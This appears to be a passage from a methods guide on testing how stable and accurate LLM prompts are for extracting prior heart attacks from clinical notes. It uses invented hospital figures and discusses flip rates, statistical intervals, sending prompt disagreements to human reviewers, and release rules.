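They also have to define Yes. Here it means that the note states that the patient had a heart attack before this visit. Everything else is No, including a note that doesn't mention the subject, since the list needs only documented cases. A few borderline notes make the definition precise:

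| Text in the note | Answer |
|---|---|
| "MI 2015, two stents" | Yes |
| "Says she had a heart attack in 2010, no records" | Yes |
| "Father had an MI at 52" | No |
| "Admitted last year with chest pain, MI ruled out" | No |
| "ECG: possible old inferior infarct" | No |

The second and fifth rows record choices that another hospital could reasonably make differently. These choices matter because Matheson and colleagues traced errors on this same question to patient-reported heart attacks and ambiguous heart tracings.

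To create the reference standard, two abstractors read every note separately and then settle their disagreements. Using values already in the hospital's database would be less work but could introduce too many errors. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study of radiation oncology notes, found by manual review that about 7.5% of the routinely recorded values were wrong. At that rate, 30 of the 400 labels would be wrong, almost as many as the 32 errors each prompt makes, and the accuracy figures would be nearly useless.

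*Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Clinical Abstraction in Pulmonary Embolism Registries* (Alwakeel, Buck and colleagues, 2025) reports that human reviewers needed about 1.5 minutes for each scan report on suspected lung clots. At that speed, two people each reviewing the same 400 notes would need 20 hours in total, and clinic notes may well take longer.

### Choosing the prompts

The prompt set should start with the wordings the hospital already uses: the vendor default, its own template, and any versions that individual teams have saved. It should then include edits that staff are likely to make, such as shortening the instructions, replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", or moving the definition from before the note to after it. The hospital's edit history is probably the best guide to these. A language model can then write a few more rewordings. At ChatEHR's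 average price of $0.16 a query, running another prompt on all 400 notes costs $64.

A prompt change that alters the variable's definition, like the criteria that McMurry and colleagues added to their longer prompts, needs a separate test. Asking "Has this patient had a heart attack?" would alter the definition, because the model might infer a heart attack from the drug list.

To check that each rewording keeps its meaning, the hospital could adapt the procedure that Alkaeed and colleagues used for medical exam questions:

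1. They took 200 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o-mini wrote ten rewordings of each. Every rewording made a different kind of change, such as expanding abbreviations or putting clinical terms into everyday language.
2. Three inference models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, compared each rewording with its original. A rewording passed if at least two of the three gave a probability of 85% or more that each text implied the other, with little sign of a contradiction. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed.
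3. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, judged whether the clinical meaning was exactly the same. They accepted 1,753.
4. A clinician reviewed the same 1,776 rewordings without seeing those verdicts, then looked again at the 23 that the language models had rejected and reinstated 8. The final set had 1,761.

The inference models removed 224 rewordings, and the later checks together removed only 15. That suggests a hospital could do most of the filtering automatically and save clinicians' time for the rest. However, the clinician reviewed only rewordings that had passed the inference check, so the study doesn't show how many of the 224 had kept their meaning. If the filter mostly rejected valid rewordings that departed furthest from the original wording, the measured flip rates would be too low.

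The researchers then ran 16 small open models on the original questions and the verified rewordings. On average, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and question set. The models answered 15% to 37% of questions correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. Recasting the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive changes, while abbreviations and switches between active and passive voice had less effect. So a prompt set that only swaps "MI" for "myocardial infarction" would probably make a model look more stable than it is.

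These rates are a poor estimate of what a hospital would find, because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and the researchers changed the case or question rather than the instructions. The checking method also needs adjustment, because an inference model compares statements, and an instruction such as "Record whether a prior heart attack is documented" is neither true nor false. The hospital could instead compare the definitions inside the prompts, such as "Yes means that the note states an earlier heart attack".

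The hospital could then give each prompt to two abstractors and ask how they would answer the borderline notes. If a rewording asked for a "confirmed" heart attack, they would probably answer No for the woman with no records, which would show the hospital that the definition had changed. This last check is common sense rather than a tested method, but it takes only a few minutes.

### Accuracy for each answer and patient group

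The invented hospital's two prompts have the same overall accuracy but make different errors.

| Reference standard | Notes | Vendor default right | Hospital template right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 91 | 75 |
| No | 300 | 277 | 293 |
| All | 400 | 368 | 368 |

With the vendor default, the model misses 9 of the 100 documented heart attacks and reports 23 that the notes don't support. With the template, it misses 25 and reports 7 unsupported ones. The vendor default is clearly better for the pharmacist's list. The research team might prefer the template, because 91% of the model's Yes answers are right with it (75 of 82), compared with 80% with the vendor default (91 of 114).

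Before choosing a prompt, the hospital should check whether chance could explain the difference in results. For paired yes/no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the notes where exactly one prompt is right. Among the documented heart attacks, the vendor default alone is right on 20 notes and the template alone on 4. If the prompts were equally good at finding heart attacks, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tests.

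The test set needs enough cases of the rarest answer that matters. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which extracted data from discharge summaries, calculated that 171 cases would measure an accuracy of about 80% to within 6 points. Alwakeel and colleagues needed 139 reports to measure an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 points, and labeled 250 from each of two sources. Those sizes are sensible for measuring overall accuracy. But if a quarter of the notes document a heart attack, as in the invented hospital, 171 notes would include only about 43 heart attacks, too few to estimate precisely how many the model misses.

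This problem is worse within smaller patient groups. Suppose 50 of the 400 notes concern patients under age 50, and only 10 of those document a heart attack. Even if the model finds all 10, it could be missing about a quarter of the heart attacks in this group. The hospital could search billing codes for more such charts, but it should report them separately, since adding them to the 400 would distort the overall rates. Billing codes also miss some patients, so the extra charts may be easier for the model than average.

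### Counting the flips

For a yes/no field, the number of flips follows from the two prompts' errors. Each prompt makes 32 errors, for a total of 64. This total counts the 8 shared errors twice, and they aren't flips because both prompts give the same wrong answer. Subtracting 16 leaves 48 flips.

> flip rate = error rate 1 + error rate 2 − 2 × shared error rate
>
> 12% = 8% + 8% − 2 × 2%

With more than two permitted answers, the flip rate can be higher, because two wrong answers may differ from each other.

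The direction of the flips matters more to the pharmacist than the total. If the hospital replaces the vendor default with its template, 24 answers become correct and 24 become incorrect, so accuracy stays the same. But 40 answers change from Yes to No and only 8 from No to Yes, so the list shrinks from 114 patients to 82. Of the 40 patients who leave the list, 20 really had a heart attack, while only 4 of the 8 who join it have a documented one.

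An abstractor should read the changed answers before anyone rewrites the prompt, because the field's definition may be at fault. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) describes a field for the reason police stopped a driver. Models disagreed about whether erratic driving counted as suspected intoxication or a traffic violation, and so did the human annotators. Rewording the prompt would not have helped until someone wrote a rule for that case. The hospital would have the same problem if many of the 48 notes with changed answers mentioned a "possible old infarct".

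The hospital also needs to rerun the unchanged vendor default as a baseline. If 4 answers differ between the two runs, random variation can explain only a small part of the 12%.

The 12% flip rate (48 of 400 notes) has a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and Arawjo both recommend the Wilson interval. The usual textbook formula for a margin of error works poorly on small samples. In the 2025 paper, 95% intervals from that formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time when the test had 100 questions.

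A test with no flips needs a different calculation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, explains the rule of three: if a study of *n* patients finds no cases of a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. If the hospital compared its prompts on 50 notes and no answer changed, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 6%, or about 600 changed entries in a registry of 10,000 patients.

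| Notes compared | Plausible upper limit if no answers change | Plausible range if 12% change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6% to 24% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% to 20% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 9% to 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% to 14% |

Many teams probably check far fewer notes. One participant in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of chart abstraction tools, described validating prompts "5 at a time". Five notes without a flip would be compatible with a true flip rate of 45%. Manual labeling is a major bottleneck for measuring accuracy, according to the same study, but counting flips doesn't require it.

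### Sending disagreements to a person

The hospital could run both prompts on every note and have an abstractor read the ones where the answers differ. In the example, the abstractor would read 48 notes and the software would enter the other 352 answers automatically. Eight of those 352 answers (2.3%) would be wrong, compared with 8% for either prompt alone. If the abstractor settles all 48 correctly, the list will include 95 of the 100 patients with a documented heart attack.

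The 8 shared errors would go into the database with no human check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake, and it applies equally to two prompts on a yes/no field:

> shared error rate = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors were unrelated, ρ would be zero, and two prompts with 8% error rates would share only two or three errors in 400 notes. The 8 shared errors in the example correspond to a correlation of about 0.18. The next table covers other correlations, with both prompts still 92% accurate.

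| Correlation between errors | Shared errors | Flips | Share of each prompt's errors sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | 0 | 64 (16%) | 100% |
| 0.18 | 8 | 48 (12%) | 75% |
| 0.49 | 17 | 30 (7.5%) | 47% |
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 0% |

At a fixed accuracy, fewer flips therefore mean that more errors are shared between prompts, so reviewers who rely on disagreement to find mistakes will catch fewer of them. A low flip rate is still good for a hospital that wants stable answers.

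The correlation in practice could easily be higher than 0.18. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the written answers of different models, and two prompts on one model probably have more in common than that. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 students wrote their own prompts for difficult science and mathematics questions and ran each question 50 times. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave mostly the same wrong answer for every student who tried the question. Typically only two or three students tried each question, and the questions are much harder than finding a heart attack in a note, but the result shows that different wording doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

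Using a second model instead of a second prompt may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, as did models from the same developer. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activity, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The second model's accuracy matters at least as much as its origin.

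Two studies of clinical text give some idea of how well routing by disagreement works:

- Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Intent Extraction*, had three models extract planned actions, such as repeating a blood test, from discharge notes and simulated consultations. A human reviewer confirmed 88.4% of the labels where the models agreed and 60.4% where they disagreed.
- Alwakeel and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with a second model, Phi-4, on reports about lung clots. With the larger Llama models, the two disagreed on only 3% to 4% of labels. The researchers put the errors remaining after human review at under 4%.

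Both results support the idea, with reservations. Apartsin and Aperstein's reviewer was a computer science student who saw the suggested label before deciding, which probably raised the confirmation rate. Phi-4 alone was 98% accurate on average, so an error rate of under 4% doesn't show that the second model improved on it. And for one of the larger Llama models, 56% of the disagreements on one set of reports came from replies that the software couldn't read, so people would have spent more than half of their reviews on formatting problems.

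Apartsin and Aperstein also give a clear example of shared error. The three models agreed about the timing of an action roughly 90% of the time, but the timing was right in only 45% of the cases a person checked. All three tended to supply a date or interval when the note gave none. Reviewing only the cases where the models disagreed would have missed most of those errors.

The hospital could find some shared errors by also asking the opposite question. It could ask the model whether "the note documents a prior heart attack" is true, and then whether "the note does not document a prior heart attack" is true. If the model accepts both, one answer must be wrong, and the hospital can tell this without labels. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. Those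 models judged general statements rather than patient notes, so the hospital would have to test how many of its 8 errors the check finds.

Adding a third prompt would also catch more errors but give the abstractor more work. *Beyond human gold standards*, a study that used several small models to classify research abstracts, found that accuracy rose when more models had to agree, but the models reached the required agreement on fewer abstracts.

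### The same cutoff under two prompts

The hospital could instead use the model's confidence and send every answer below a cutoff to an abstractor. Suppose it chooses a cutoff of 0.90 with the vendor default and keeps that cutoff for the template.

| Method | Notes a person reads | Automatic answers | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor default, no review | 0 | 400 | 32 (8.0%) |
| Disagreement between the prompts | 48 | 352 | 8 (2.3%) |
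| Vendor default, cutoff 0.90 | 100 | 300 | 6 (2.0%) |
| Hospital template, cutoff 0.90 | 40 | 360 | 20 (5.6%) |
| Hospital template, cutoff 0.95 | 120 | 280 | 5 (1.8%) |

After the prompt changes, the abstractor's queue shrinks from 100 notes to 40, but the software enters more than three times as many wrong answers as before. The hospital has to refit the cutoff for the template. Raising it to 0.95 brings the error rate back below 2% but lengthens the queue.

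A calibration score might not reveal the problem. Suppose that, under both prompts, the average confidence is 97% for answers above the 0.90 cutoff and 75% for those below it. With the vendor default, 98% and 74% of those answers are right, so the expected calibration error is 1 point. With the template, 94% and 70% are right, so the error is between 3 and 5 points. Both scores look good, but even a small gap matters above the cutoff, because nobody reviews those answers. The hospital should check their accuracy separately for each prompt.

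An instruction to decline when unsure needs the same treatment. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o declined 72% of the questions on a factual test, but only 35% with a more neutral prompt that left out the cautionary language. In every combination of model and test, the models still declined more often on questions they would have got wrong. A small edit to such an instruction could therefore halve or double an abstractor's queue, even if the model still declines mostly the harder notes.

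In the invented figures, routing by disagreement leaves two more errors than the vendor default's cutoff but requires less than half as much reading. Real data could easily favor the cutoff, so the hospital should compare both methods on its own labeled notes.

A flagged answer will often be right, whichever method the hospital uses. In *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, a study of medical speech transcription, about 56% of the words flagged as high risk were real errors. In the heart attack example, the vendor default was right on half of the 48 disputed notes. If abstractors expect this, they may approve the vendor default's answer without reading the note. The software should therefore hide both answers until abstractors have entered their own.

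### The release rule

The invented hospital could have written this rule before the test:

- The whole process, including human review, must find at least 90% of documented heart attacks, and at least 80% in every patient group.
- No more than 4% of the automatic answers may be wrong.
- Abstractors may have to read no more than a quarter of the notes.

The vendor default alone finds 91% of the heart attacks but fails the second condition, because 8% of its answers are wrong. The template alone fails the first two conditions. Using both prompts and sending disagreements to a person meets all the overall limits. This approach finds 95% of the heart attacks, has a 2.3% error rate and puts 12% of notes in the queue.

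Ten documented heart attacks among patients under 50 are too few to show that the model finds 80% of the heart attacks in this group. Until the hospital has labeled more of these patients' charts, an abstractor could read all of their notes. This would add at most 50 notes to the 48 disputed ones and keep the queue just below a quarter of the 400.

Whether the hospital should release the field depends on how it applies the 4% error limit. The measured error rate is 2.3% (8 errors in 352 answers), with a plausible range of 1.2% to 4.4%, so the field passes if the limit applies to the measured rate but not if it applies to the upper end of the range. With twice as many notes and the same rates, the upper end would be 3.7% and the field would pass either way. Using the upper end makes sense for a list that affects treatment, while the measured rate could be enough for an internal count.

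None of the studies shows that 4% or 90% is the right limit for this field. The hospital should record who chose these numbers and why. This may also help with any change records that device or safety rules require. The hospital should not add a maximum flip rate without the accuracy conditions, because a prompt that always produces No would meet that maximum.

### When to test again

The hospital should rerun all 400 labeled notes if the supplier changes the model, and whenever it can't confirm which version is running. Changing how the model runs can matter too. For example, hospitals that keep a model on their own computers often compress it to save memory. Alkaeed and colleagues describe the effect of compression as small overall, but on one set of questions it raised the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 3% to 7%.

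For a light rewording of the prompt, the hospital can start by counting how many answers flip on unlabeled notes and checking any confidence cutoff on labeled ones. If the definition of Yes changes, the hospital needs new labels, at least for the notes the change affects. When a new clinic joins, the hospital needs labeled notes from that clinic. For a new use, such as the research study, the team returns to step 1 because the consequences of the two errors have changed.

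Between tests, the clinic can use the disagreement rate to watch for problems without extra work. If the clinic produces 500 notes a month and the true rate stays at 12%, about 60 notes will go to the abstractor, and the number should vary by chance between about 46 and 74 in most months. A month with 100 would justify an immediate look at the disputed notes. A sudden change in the share of Yes answers would too, although a new group of patients could also cause that.

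A fall in disagreements also needs attention, because a model update could make both prompts miss the same heart attacks. The queue would then shorten while more patients were wrongly left off the list. To catch this, an abstractor could read 50 notes a month, chosen at random from those where both prompts answered No. In the example, 5 of the 278 agreed No answers are wrong, so the sample would contain about one missed heart attack a month. Three or four in one month would be a reason to rerun the model on the labeled notes.
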